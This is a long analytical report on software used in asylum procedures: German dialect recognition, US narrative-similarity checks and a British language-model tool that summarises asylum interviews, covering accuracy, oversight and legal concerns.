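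A person's speech also reflects where they have lived. An Afghan who grew up as a refugee in Iran may speak like an Iranian but have no right to Iranian citizenship. The software could identify the accent correctly and still point the official to the wrong country. Children whose parents speak different dialects may not fit any one model. When members of parliament asked how DIAS allowed for changes in speech over a lifetime, the federal government replied in *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) that acquired language competence was irrelevant because the software focuses on phonetics. This does not answer the question, because pronunciation also changes when people move.

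People also adapt their speech to the listener, which linguists call accommodation. An applicant may use formal Arabic with an official, or avoid local words that an interpreter from another country might not know. The applicant describes a picture alone over the phone, which removes some of this pressure, but a government office is still a formal setting. The published recognition rates do not show how well the software performs on people who adapt their speech this way.

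In 2018 the German government acknowledged that errors can arise from recordings with too little speech and from the small number of stored samples. Members of parliament had obtained a report based on only 25.7 seconds of speech, although BAMF's instructions required two minutes. Staff are supposed to repeat a recording that is too short. Beck adds that people with a lisp or a stutter may still have to take the test, even though BAMF says it usually exempts them.

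### How human analysts work

Since 1998, BAMF has commissioned reports from linguists, known as language analysis for the determination of origin. The linguists work from recordings of about 30 minutes. The German government said in 2017 that the software needs only two minutes because the applicant speaks alone, while the longer recordings often include the official and an interpreter. It also said a linguist's report counts as evidence and carries more weight than the software's result.

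In 2004, an international group of linguists published guidelines for language analysis in asylum cases. The group accepted that qualified linguists can draw reasonable conclusions about where a person was socialised, meaning where they learned to be a member of a local society, but rejected language analysis as a reliable way to determine nationality. It also warned against expecting a person to speak only one variety of a language. It advised linguists to express their confidence in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely", because the method does not support numerical statements of certainty.

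DIAS departs from the guidelines on the last point because its main output is percentages. A linguist can also ask about an applicant's childhood and explain why a few Iraqi features in a Syrian's speech do not matter, but the DIAS report contains no such explanation.

Linguists can also be wrong, so their analysis is not a perfect standard for judging the software. In 2016 they confirmed the claimed origin in only 324 of 702 reports and could not confirm it with certainty in the rest. This does not show that they are more suspicious than DIAS, because BAMF orders their reports in a small number of doubtful cases, while the software tests thousands of people. Comparing both methods on the same applicants would be more informative, but as of 2017 the government had not recorded how often they agreed. BAMF does not automatically order a linguist's report when the software's result conflicts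 with the claimed origin, but it can do so in exceptional cases if doubts remain after the interview.

### One indication among several

The government's main defence is that DIAS does not decide anything. In its 2022 and 2023 answers, it described the result as one indication among several, which helps officials ask specific questions about origin. Applicants can respond to a mismatch in the interview, and the official must consider all the information in the case. A wrong result might then even help a truthful applicant, who could explain a childhood in Iran before the official decided.

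BAMF's instructions give the software a larger role. The *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, written for the staff who register claims, lists among its aims better checks on the plausibility of applicants' statements and more valid asylum decisions. The government has also praised the tool because dialect is often the only indication apart from the applicant's word. In those cases, the "one indication among several" is weighed only against the statement that the official is trying to check.

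Critics doubt that officials treat the software's result as only a hint. According to AlgorithmWatch, the result has strongly influenced some people's cases. Beck warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and reports that BAMF staff receive no specific training on it. She also found that the office could not say precisely how the software's report affects the final decision. In 2018 the government did not know how many applications had been refused because the result did not support the applicant's account.

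The questions that follow a mismatch could do harm even if the official never cites the software. If an official asks a truthful woman 20 more questions about streets, schools and festivals in her home town, she has 20 more chances to contradict something she said earlier. A hostile tone could make her more nervous and her answers less clear. The refusal might then cite only her inconsistencies, and neither she nor a court would see that a wrong dialect result had prompted the questions. The published figures don't measure how often this happens, but it is plausible because truthful accounts change easily.

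### The position in 2025 and 2026

BAMF was still using DIAS in November 2026. The German government's *Einsatz der Dialekterkennungssoftware DIAS im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2026) again described the result as a hint that officials can use to ask specific questions about the claimed country of origin.

The government said in early 2025 that BAMF had not used the software on native Pashto speakers since April 2023, although the Pashto model remained active. It explained that skipping the test made it quicker to process the large number of Afghan claims. The members of parliament who asked about DIAS in 2026 found this odd, since the tool is supposed to make officials' work easier. The decision suggests that BAMF can manage without the software for a large group of applicants.

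The software had cost about €4 million by August 2022. The government says it has avoided the need for many linguists' reports, which are more expensive. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, judged BAMF's digital tools costly, error-prone and seldom helpful. Germany nevertheless plans to use AI more widely to process asylum decisions, visa applications and residence permits, as Köver and Biselli reported in *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (2026).

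An independent evaluation could help settle the dispute over accuracy. The government announced in 2017 that researchers would study the software the following year, but in 2022 it was still preparing to involve a university. The technical university TH Nürnberg evaluated the software in 2024. When Beck's Verfassungsblog article appeared in June 2026, BAMF had neither published the results nor set a date for doing so.

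## United States software that compares asylum narratives

In the United States, software has compared asylum applicants' written stories with one another, on the theory that shared wording can reveal a copied and invented claim. The best-known program, Asylum Text Analytics, belonged to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that handles asylum applications from people who are not already in deportation proceedings. These applicants fill in Form I-589 in English, answering open-ended questions about the harm they have suffered or fear, and may attach a longer declaration.

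### The fraud cases behind the software

Organised fraud is the best argument for comparing stories. In its 2015 report GAO-16-50, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a New York investigation that had led to charges against 30 people for alleged immigration fraud schemes by March 2014. USCIS had granted asylum to 829 applicants associated with the attorneys and preparers in the case, and immigration courts had granted it to another 3,709. GAO did not find that all 4,538 claims were false, and a dishonest preparer can have truthful clients. But when a preparer reuses a story, an officer reading one file at a time will probably miss the repetition.

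USCIS was poorly equipped to look for such traces because it kept asylum applications on paper and had no electronic record of applicants' written statements. Officers told GAO that they could spot possible fraud by comparing applications, but only with a lot of manual work. USCIS ended the asylum status of 374 people for fraud from fiscal year 2010 through 2014. That figure is a poor measure of how common fraud was, because it includes only cases that USCIS both discovered and pursued.

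GAO recommended tools that could find patterns across applications, and USCIS began work on them in fiscal year 2016. In October 2018, USCIS showed GAO a new tool that was already in use. GAO did not name the tool, so it may have been an early version of Asylum Text Analytics or a different program.

### The 2022 disclosure and the lawsuit over records

DHS listed Asylum Text Analytics in a public inventory of its AI tools in 2022. The linguist Jeremy Rud traces the plan to at least 2019. Rud (2023) writes in *Asylum Text Analytics as an Algorithmic Silver Bullet* that USCIS intended to scan all incoming applications for "boilerplate language and other patterns or anomalies". A former USCIS chief technology officer also spoke of flagging possible fraud when applicants' stories "don't align". That sounds more like checking for contradictions than for copied text. USCIS has not published the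 patterns it looks for.

*Automating Deportation* (2024), a report by the immigrant-rights group Mijente, says that the program automatically searched millions of applications to determine which were fraudulent. DHS describes it more narrowly, as identifying "plagiarism-based fraud" by looking for common language patterns, and does not say that the program decided any claim.

In December 2022 the advocacy group Refugees International requested records about the program under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked how developers had trained the software to detect fraud, how officers used its reports and how it affected different groups of applicants. Refugees International was especially concerned about people who had no lawyer or didn't speak English. Two years later, still without an answer, it sued USCIS with the help of a Harvard law clinic and the law firm Jenner & Block. Frankel (2025),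 in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, dates the complaint to 20 December 2024.

According to Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*, the only public information about the program besides the inventory was a privacy assessment of the application that ran it. The group also complained that DHS had listed the program inconsistently.

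### Whether the comparisons stopped

Sources conflict on whether DHS had shut down Asylum Text Analytics by the end of 2024. Shah (2025) writes in *Five Findings from an Analysis* that it had. Shah directs Just Futures Law, an organisation that had campaigned against DHS's use of AI. But a copy of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) saved on 13 January 2025 lists the program under "Operation and Maintenance", while marking several other tools as no longer in use.

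The saved copy is weak evidence that the program was still running, because DHS had already archived the page and warned that it might be out of date. DHS published an updated inventory in December 2024 (Hysen, 2024, *AI at DHS*). But a program's absence from the inventory would not prove that DHS had stopped using it. Shah notes that DHS had stopped using some of the tools it called "retired" but had removed others only because it decided they were not AI.

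A later inventory contains a tool with almost the same purpose. Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post by an immigration services company, describes entry DHS-130, the "Text Analytics Data Science Sentence Similarity Model". The directorate responsible for refugees and asylum uses it to find similar language in the narrative parts of applications. The post mentions events in September 2025, so it was written well after the reported shutdown. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (July 2026) described four tools that DHS had retired since January, and the similarity model was not among them.

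Asylum Text Analytics has probably ended as a separately listed program, but USCIS appears to have continued comparing narratives. It is unclear whether DHS-130 is the same program renamed, part of it or its replacement.

### How a program finds similar narratives

DHS has published only an outline of the method. The middle column of the table combines the department's description of Asylum Text Analytics with Alma's account of the later model. The last column shows how such programs usually work, which may differ from what USCIS built.

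| Step | Documented | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the text | The programs use digitised narrative sections of application forms | Split each narrative into sentences or short runs of words |
| Turn text into numbers | Natural language processing and machine learning | Count words, or have a neural network convert each sentence |
| Score similarity | The programs look for common language patterns | Calculate the angle between two lists of numbers |
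| Group the files | "Data graphing" and clustering | Link files that score above a threshold, then collect linked files |
| Use the result | Officers may review the patterns | Show the largest or closest groups first |

A vector here is a list of numbers that represents a text. In the simplest version, each number shows how often a particular word appears. For example, the sentences "soldiers burned our house" and "soldiers burned our shop" contain five different words between them: soldiers, burned, our, house and shop. The first sentence becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the second becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).

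The usual score is cosine similarity. For two vectors **a** and **b**, it is

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The program calculates the top half by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, which gives 3 here. The bottom half is the product of the two vectors' lengths, 2 × 2, so the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the accounts have no words in common, and 1 means they use the same words in the same proportions. Programs often give rare words more weight, because two accounts that both mention an obscure village have more in common than two that both contain the word "our".

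Comparing word counts misses rewording. "Troops set fire to our home" scores only 0.20 against the first sentence because the two share only the word "our". A neural network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings would probably rate them as close. Using such a network makes it harder for a fraudster to escape detection by changing a few words, but it also makes the program more likely to match two people who independently describe the same kind of attack.

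The program then links files that score above a threshold. If file 1 shares a paragraph with file 2, and file 2 shares a different paragraph with file 3, the simplest clustering method puts all three in one cluster. Files 1 and 3 may have nothing in common, but an officer who sees only that they are in the same cluster could suspect both.

Accidental matches also become more common as the archive grows. An archive of a million narratives contains about 500 billion pairs to compare. If one unrelated pair in a million matched by accident, independently of the others, the average narrative would have one accidental match and about 63 per cent of narratives would have at least one. Designers can reduce accidental matches by requiring longer shared passages or several matches, but stricter rules miss more copies.

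### Why truthful accounts can match

Many applicants do not write their narratives alone. Rud spent 17 months with an organisation whose volunteers and lawyers help migrants who have no lawyer fill in the form. He points out that officials treat the applicant as the sole author, although smugglers, advocates, lawyers and other migrants may have influenced the account. A volunteer who helps 200 people will probably organise their stories in similar ways and use the same phrases for fear, threats and police inaction. The legal definition of a refugee encourages this, because every applicant needs to connect the harm to one of the same five grounds.

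Translation can also make different accounts more alike. If ten women describe a beating in ten different ways in Tigrinya, one interpreter may use the same English sentence for several of them. A translation program may likewise choose one standard English phrase for several different originals. Frankel cites research showing that software meant to detect AI-written text is biased against non-native English speakers. That research did not test similarity software, but people with a small English vocabulary may also be more likely to choose the same words.

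Some accounts match because the same thing happened to both people. If soldiers arrested two brothers in the same raid, both should describe the same trucks, officer and school used as a prison. Under UNHCR's guidance, agreement with relatives and witnesses is a sign of credibility, so one official could take a match as support for a claim while another suspects fraud.

Two independent witnesses may both remember a red truck, but they are unlikely to describe it in the same unusual 30-word sentence. Long identical passages are therefore good evidence of a common author or source. They are much weaker evidence that the events are invented, since the common author may be an honest volunteer. An applicant with little English may also copy a friend's paragraph about conditions in their country and add it to a true account of their own arrest.

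### An illustration with 100,000 narratives

Suppose that 5 per cent of 100,000 narratives are copied fabrications, and that a program catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4,000 of the 5,000 copied fabrications and 4,750 of the other 95,000 narratives, so about 54 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Nobody has published real figures for either US tool.

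The result depends heavily on how common copying is and how often the program makes false matches:

| Copied fabrications | Wrongly flagged share of the rest | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 54% |
| 5% | 1% | 4,000 | 950 | 19% |
| 1% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 55% |

The hypothetical program is far better than most credibility cues. It is 16 times as likely to flag a copied fabrication as any other narrative, whereas the average person in Bond and DePaulo's experiments was 1.2 times as likely to disbelieve a lie as a truth. If accidental matches were the only cause of wrong flags, the program could keep them to 5 per cent only if no more than about one in two million pairs of unrelated narratives matched.

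The program would also miss 1,000 copied fabrications. It would flag an invented story written from scratch only by mistake, so some of the 4,750 wrongly flagged applicants may not be truthful.

Wrong flags would probably be spread unevenly. If most of them came from shared templates, the program might flag almost all the clients of a few busy legal clinics and hardly anyone else. With an overall rate of 5 per cent, the rate among people who relied on free legal help would then be much higher.

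DHS describes its tools as decision support and says that officers make the final decisions, according to Alma. Officer review protects truthful applicants only if the officer can find out why two accounts match. Suppose officers interview all 8,750 flagged applicants and judge them as accurately as the average participant in the lie-detection experiments. If all the wrongly flagged applicants are truthful, the officers will disbelieve about 1,880 of the people with copied fabrications and 1,850 of the truthful ones. Checking who prepared and translated each application would be a more useful way to review the flags.

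Yael Schacher of Refugees International asked whether officers give flagged applicants a chance to explain wording that their applications share with others. The consequences of a mistake can go beyond a refusal of asylum because, as Frankel notes, people whose applications the government labels frivolous also lose other rights.

### Referral to immigration court without an interview

Applicants are now less certain to get a chance to explain anything to an asylum officer. USCIS used to offer every applicant an interview before deciding a claim. *Affirmative Asylum Referrals Without Interview* (USCIS, 2026), a rule that took effect on 28 July 2026, allows officers to refer some applicants to immigration court from the file alone. A referral starts deportation proceedings, in which a judge considers the asylum claim afresh, with a government lawyer on the other side. USCIS still interviews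 applicants before it grants or denies asylum itself.

Officers can refer people who applied too late, who are legally barred from asylum for reasons such as a serious crime, or whose claims fail on the merits. They can also refer someone as a matter of discretion without first deciding whether that person is a refugee. USCIS says it will continue to interview applicants who have a lawful basis to remain in the country.

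The main reason for the change is the backlog. USCIS had 1,434,145 pending applications, and 444,724 (31 per cent) could be affected because they appeared to have been filed after the one-year deadline. For future applications, it estimates that up to 132,167 people a year could be referred without an interview, not counting those whose claims fail on the merits. USCIS argues that interviewing people who will end up in court anyway duplicates work and delays stronger claims. It also wants to start deportation proceedings sooner against people it considers dangerous.

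USCIS says that interviews rarely help late applicants overcome the deadline. It notes that about 77 per cent of the late applications filed in fiscal years 2021 to 2025 and referred after an interview failed because of the deadline. But this figure excludes applicants who received asylum. The agency's table shows 14,254 grants and 16,870 referrals, so 46 per cent of these outcomes were grants.

That share should be treated with some caution because more than half of the grants involved applications filed in 2023, and without that year it falls to 28 per cent. The table also includes people whose entry date was missing or wrong, some of whom may have applied on time, though an interview is a good opportunity to correct such an error. USCIS accepts that it may refer some people to whom it could have granted asylum, but expects this to be rare.

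The rule also removes the requirement that a referral letter assess the applicant's credibility, though the letter must still give the reason for the referral. USCIS says this saves time when credibility is not the reason, and that officers can still include an assessment when it is.

MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, objects that the rule lets officers judge credibility from a paper application alone, which it says DHS has no legal authority to permit. It also points out that USCIS's explanation differs from the text of the regulation, which requires a credibility assessment only for denials. An officer could therefore refer someone for lack of credibility without setting out the assessment.

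Judging credibility on paper removes demeanour, one of the cues named in the REAL ID Act, but research on lie detection suggests that this alone would reduce accuracy only slightly. Losing the chance to ask questions matters more. USCIS training material quoted by MALDEF calls a non-adversarial interview that builds rapport the most effective way of "eliciting credible information". Rud saw follow-up questions help at a clinic, where an Afghan woman said at one point that her son's kidnapping had lasted 15 days and at another that it had lasted a month. An officer with only those two figures might have seen a contradiction, but a volunteer asked her more and helped her document what had happened.

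Officers may request more evidence in writing, but they do not have to. USCIS plans to warn applicants that the form and its attachments may be their only chance to prove their case to the agency. Applicants with lawyers can respond by filing longer, more carefully prepared narratives, while those without lawyers may rely more on templates and the same few helpers, which would make their accounts more alike.

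In a public comment on 28 September 2026 asking DHS to rescind the rule, MALDEF also argued that DHS should have invited comments before the rule took effect, that the rule cannot lawfully apply to unaccompanied children and that it will probably violate due process. USCIS says that the change is procedural and that no statute gives applicants a right to an interview.

USCIS says it could scan applications electronically to find cases suitable for referral, and an officer would then review the file. Its examples of what it could scan for are the date of entry, the filing date and the results of security checks. They do not include similarity between narratives, so the statement is not evidence that text-comparison software selects people for referral.

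## The British tool that summarises asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office normally interviews asylum applicants before deciding their claims. Since April 2026, the deciding official has been able to read a summary of the interview transcript generated by Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS). This tool uses a large language model, a type of AI trained on text. ACS does not score credibility or look for fraud, but it leaves out most of the applicant's words and rephrases the rest, which can change how consistent and detailed the account seems.

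### What the two tools do

A British interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. ACS uses a model to produce a short document from the transcript, which should help officials learn or recall a case more quickly, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Home Office has not published the prompt, the written instructions to the model on what to include. In the piloted version, the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool technically simple.

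The Home Office's other tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), deals with countries rather than applicants. An official types a question, and the tool finds and summarises relevant passages from the Home Office's notes on conditions in the country. Those notes already condense other reports, so Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls the results "summaries of summaries". The group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against both tools.

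| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Transcript of the applicant's interview | Home Office notes on countries |
| Output | A summary document | Answers to typed questions |
| References to the source | None in the pilot | Yes |
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
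| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Available to all caseworkers | April 2026 | July 2025 |

Both tools write new sentences, whereas an ordinary search engine points to existing ones. Johari (2026), writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, argues that ACS reconstructs the applicant's account without showing where its version departs from the original. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, but a short summary of a 50-page interview would still have to omit almost everything the applicant said.

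### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two eight-week phases at two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. Sixty officials used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each phase, and all of them logged their own cases. Those with the tool took 23 minutes less on average to review a transcript, a saving of 32 per cent. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

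Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not publish how many summaries contained invented facts and how many left out real ones.

After the first phase, 26 of the 60 users answered a survey. Six of them (23 per cent) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Most (77 per cent) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office left a second survey out of its analysis because only six people replied.

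The Home Office also compared the quality of a sample of decisions made with and without ACS. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected quality. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when an official relies on one. If the 9 per cent rate held in ordinary use without that screening, officials would receive about 90 bad summaries in every 1,000.

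The quality reviews were also a rough measure. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's June 2026 report, gives figures for the year to March 2025, which included both phases of the pilot. When senior staff rechecked specialists' assessments of decisions, only 28 per cent of the scores were satisfactory. Reviews this unreliable could easily miss a moderate effect of the tool, good or bad.

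None of the 11 officials interviewed after the second phase thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is some evidence that they didn't deliberately rely on the summaries, but people can't easily tell how much an early impression of a case has shaped their reading of the rest. The Home Office described the pilots as small and recommended a full evaluation after the rollout.

### How a summary can create a contradiction

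Suppose a woman gives this answer in her asylum interview. The example is invented.

> "They took me in March, I think, or maybe April. The snow had gone. They kept me for ten days. No, sorry, seven. Ten was my brother. One of the guards raped me. I didn't tell the first officer because the interpreter was a man from my town."

In her earlier written statement, she says soldiers arrested her in April and held her for a week. She does not mention rape. A model might summarise the interview as follows: "Soldiers arrested the claimant in March and detained her for ten days. A guard raped her. She did not disclose this to the first officer."

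| Point | Interview | Summary | Earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of arrest | March or April | March | April |
| Length of detention | Ten days, corrected to seven | Ten days | A week |
| Rape | Disclosed, with a reason for the delay | Disclosed, with no reason | Not mentioned |

The woman's two accounts are consistent, but an official who compared the summary with her earlier statement would find two contradictions and an unexplained late disclosure.

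Of the three problems, only the ten days is plainly false. She did say "March", and she did keep the rape from the first officer. A checker who looked in the transcript for support for each sentence of the summary might therefore catch only the false one. To find the others, the checker would have to read the transcript for what the summary omits.

A summary can easily omit small qualifications because they take up space and seldom change the outline of a story, but in an asylum case they can matter more than the outline. It can also err in the applicant's favour. If a man gives two incompatible dates 30 pages apart, the model may report only one of them, and the official may never ask about the other.

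A reference beside each statement would make such mistakes easier to find. The official could click on "ten days" and see the correction in the next sentence. References would help less with an omission, because the summary would contain nothing to click on. Some pilot users also said that ACS saved them little time because it lacked references.

### What the checks found after the rollout

ACS became operational on 27 April 2026. An MP had asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and described general quality checks and an inbox for reporting errors. He did not mention screening summaries before use, which had been the pilot's main protection.

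Specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout, according to figures that the Home Office released under freedom of information law. Illingworth (2026) reports the figures in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, an article for the newsletter Slow AI.

| Result of the first check | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 139 | 68% |
| Failed | 45 | 22% |
| Neither | 19 | 9% |

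The published figures do not explain the 19, but the number of second reviews suggests a possible explanation. Summaries go to a second review if they fail or if a checker flags them, and specialists had completed 56 of these reviews. If the 56 included all 45 failures, the other 11 must have been flagged without failing. Those 11 could be among the 19, and the remaining eight may have been waiting for a second review, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

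Thirty of the 56 summaries failed the second review. If the second result is final and all 56 came from the original 203, the failure rate is 15 per cent, or up to 19 per cent if the remaining eight also fail. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group points out that the failure rates at the first stage (22 per cent) and the second (15 per cent) are both well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

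The comparison is not exact, because the Home Office changed what counts as a bad summary. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. Under the current rule, which the Home Office described in a September 2026 response quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails in either of two circumstances:

- The specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid".
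- It scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning its factual agreement with the transcript.

One of the marking form's three other criteria is relevance, which covers whether the summary has left out the most important facts. A low relevance score does not make a summary fail. A specialist might still decide that a summary with a large gap is useless for orientation, but the rule does not require this. In the invented example, "ten days" should lower the consistency score. The missing reason for late disclosure would affect only relevance, and a specialist could reasonably still find the summary a useful overview of the case.

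The live failure rate may therefore leave out some summaries that the pilot would have rejected. It is also unclear how well the 203 summaries represent the rest, because the Home Office has not disclosed how it chose them or how many ACS produced. Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked 0.3 per cent, based on about 70,000 cases from April to July. The true share could be higher, because some cases may not have had a summary and the tool ran for only about three of those four months.

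The group goes too far in saying that ACS summaries have no quality assurance, because its own figures come from the specialists' checks. The criticism fits APS better. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that experts were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. The APS pilot measured users' confidence rather than accuracy. Of the 39 people who answered the survey, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and 5 per cent were not.

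The inbox for ACS errors received seven reports from all users in four months. Specialists found 45 failures in a small sample, which suggests that officials seldom notice bad summaries or seldom report them. Bad summaries are hard to notice unless the official compares them with the transcript. Illingworth reasonably concludes that the seven reports are better evidence about the inbox than about the tool.

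### Whether officials read the transcript

The Home Office's main answer to its critics is that people read the evidence and make every decision. A spokesperson told the magazine WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers find their way through interview records and policy information and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If officials do read the full transcript, they will see the woman correct ten days to seven, and the faulty summary will probably do little harm.

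Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript. The objection is partly persuasive, but the pilot does not prove that officials skipped the transcript. The average review with ACS took 49 minutes, long enough to read about 12,000 words at 250 words a minute. An official might read the whole transcript once, then use the summary as a reminder instead of rereading the transcript.

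Even this use carries a risk, because an official writing a refusal needs the exact words. If the summary is the last thing they read, "ten days" may end up in the decision. An official who conducted the interview may remember the correction, and in the inspector's survey of decision-makers, 73 per cent said their unit always or often had the interviewer decide the claim as well. But staff turnover was 42 per cent a year, so some cases probably pass to someone who has never met the applicant.

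Norris said that in quality checks, reviewers assess whether the official considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. The Home Office aims to sample 2 per cent of decisions. Reviewers do not assess the AI summary in these checks, and even if a decision cites the transcript, they may not know how carefully the official read it.

Tuckett's report gives reasons to expect decision-makers to take shortcuts. Of the 252 who answered questions about their work, 84 per cent thought senior managers put quantity first, and 2 per cent thought they put quality first. Eighty-six per cent disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target.

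Time pressure also affected the interviews that ACS now summarises. The standard slot was two hours, and more than three-quarters of the decision-makers said this was too short for a thorough interview. Inspectors found cases in which officials had asked applicants to keep answers brief or failed to explore important facts. Even an accurate summary of such an interview would lack those facts.

The inspector's evidence suggests that some mistakes favour applicants. In 2025 a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant protection and found that 37 lacked enough supporting evidence. A tool that helped officials find the relevant part of a transcript might improve grants as well as refusals. The 2024 pilot was not designed to test whether ACS does this.

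The inspection took place between June and December 2025, before the general rollout of ACS, and only six of the surveyed decision-makers had used it. Inspectors found that APS's "effectiveness and reliability were varied" and that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. But the misuse shows that busy officials do not always follow rules about AI, and they may not always follow the rule that they must read everything.

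It is not clear that the tools have made the whole system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 per cent. These changes may have nothing to do with ACS, since staffing and the mix of cases also affect output. But they do not support the idea that saving 23 minutes on a transcript leads to quicker decisions.

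### The March 2026 legal opinion

Open Rights Group commissioned and published a legal opinion on the tools, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The barristers found that officials cannot trace a statement in an ACS summary back to the transcript and that applicants cannot check the summary. They also found no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the original material. In Parliament the following month, Norris stated the rule about reading all the evidence.

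The barristers then consider what might make the use of the tools unlawful:

- Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, and it requires a rigorous examination of claims that a person faces either. A practice that risks overlooking important facts, without adequate safeguards, would probably fall short.
- Public authorities must make reasonable enquiries before they act. The Home Office risks breaching this duty if it does not properly assess the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions.
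- An official who relies on a summary instead of fully examining the transcript may reach a decision by an irrational process, even if the result could be defended on other grounds.

Whether a particular refusal was unlawful would depend on how the official used the summary, and an opinion written for a campaigning organisation is not a court ruling. An applicant who wanted to bring a challenge would first have to find out that the Home Office had used ACS. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims.

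UK data protection law requires personal data, including a summary of someone's detention and rape, to be accurate, and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. Applicants may correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth notes, but they do not see the summary. Open Rights Group argues that denying them the chance to correct it could breach the law. Giving applicants the summary with the transcript would be a simple remedy, since they are the most likely to notice that a reason or a correction is missing.

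British public bodies also have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect people with different characteristics, such as race, sex and disability. The Home Office says its equality assessments show that the tools comply. In the pilot, it found no significant difference in outcomes between officials with and without ACS for applicants of the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test every characteristic. The barristers think this is too little testing for a national rollout.

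Better monitoring would require data that the Home Office has struggled to collect. In 2023 the inspector recommended that the Home Office routinely record applicants' vulnerabilities and protected characteristics. The recommendation was still open during the 2025 inspection, and the Home Office had given itself until March 2026 to carry it out. Without these records, it would be hard to tell whether ACS makes more mistakes with, for example, traumatised people whose accounts contain many hesitations and corrections.

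Outsiders have little material to do the work themselves. The Home Office has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who oversees both data protection and freedom of information, ruled that the Home Office could withhold material about the pilot evaluation. The decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), relies on exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence. It did not address whether ACS complies with data protection law.

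Neither tool appears in the government's public register of algorithms, although the Home Office says it is completing the records. Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook. The government published the Playbook in February 2025, after the pilots but before it gave either tool to all caseworkers.

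### Whether an inspection has been announced

The borders inspectorate had not announced an inspection of either tool by late October 2026. WIRED reported that month that the inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspection topics for the following year. The inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about AI but could not confirm any topic before publishing its priorities.

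ICIBI has begun a related inspection, listed in its *Current inspections*, of how the Home Office reviews some refusals before an appeal. In 2024, 74 per cent of the refusals that the review unit withdrew were wrong or partly flawed. If reviewers compared the reasons for a refusal with the interview transcript, they could discover that a supposed contradiction had come from an ACS summary.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office has no plans for such an audit, saying the tools are still at an early stage, but it has promised to publish updated evaluations of the rollout.

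## What a model learns from past asylum decisions

The British tools deal with one pending claim at a time. Researchers have also applied software to past decisions to study how officials reason or to predict what they will decide.

### Labelling the Danish board's findings

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the credibility findings in decisions of the Danish Refugee Appeals Board. Experts had done this only for small samples, and the board's website holds more than 10,000 decisions. The models had to label each decision by whether the board believed the core of the applicant's account, disbelieved it, or did not assess it.

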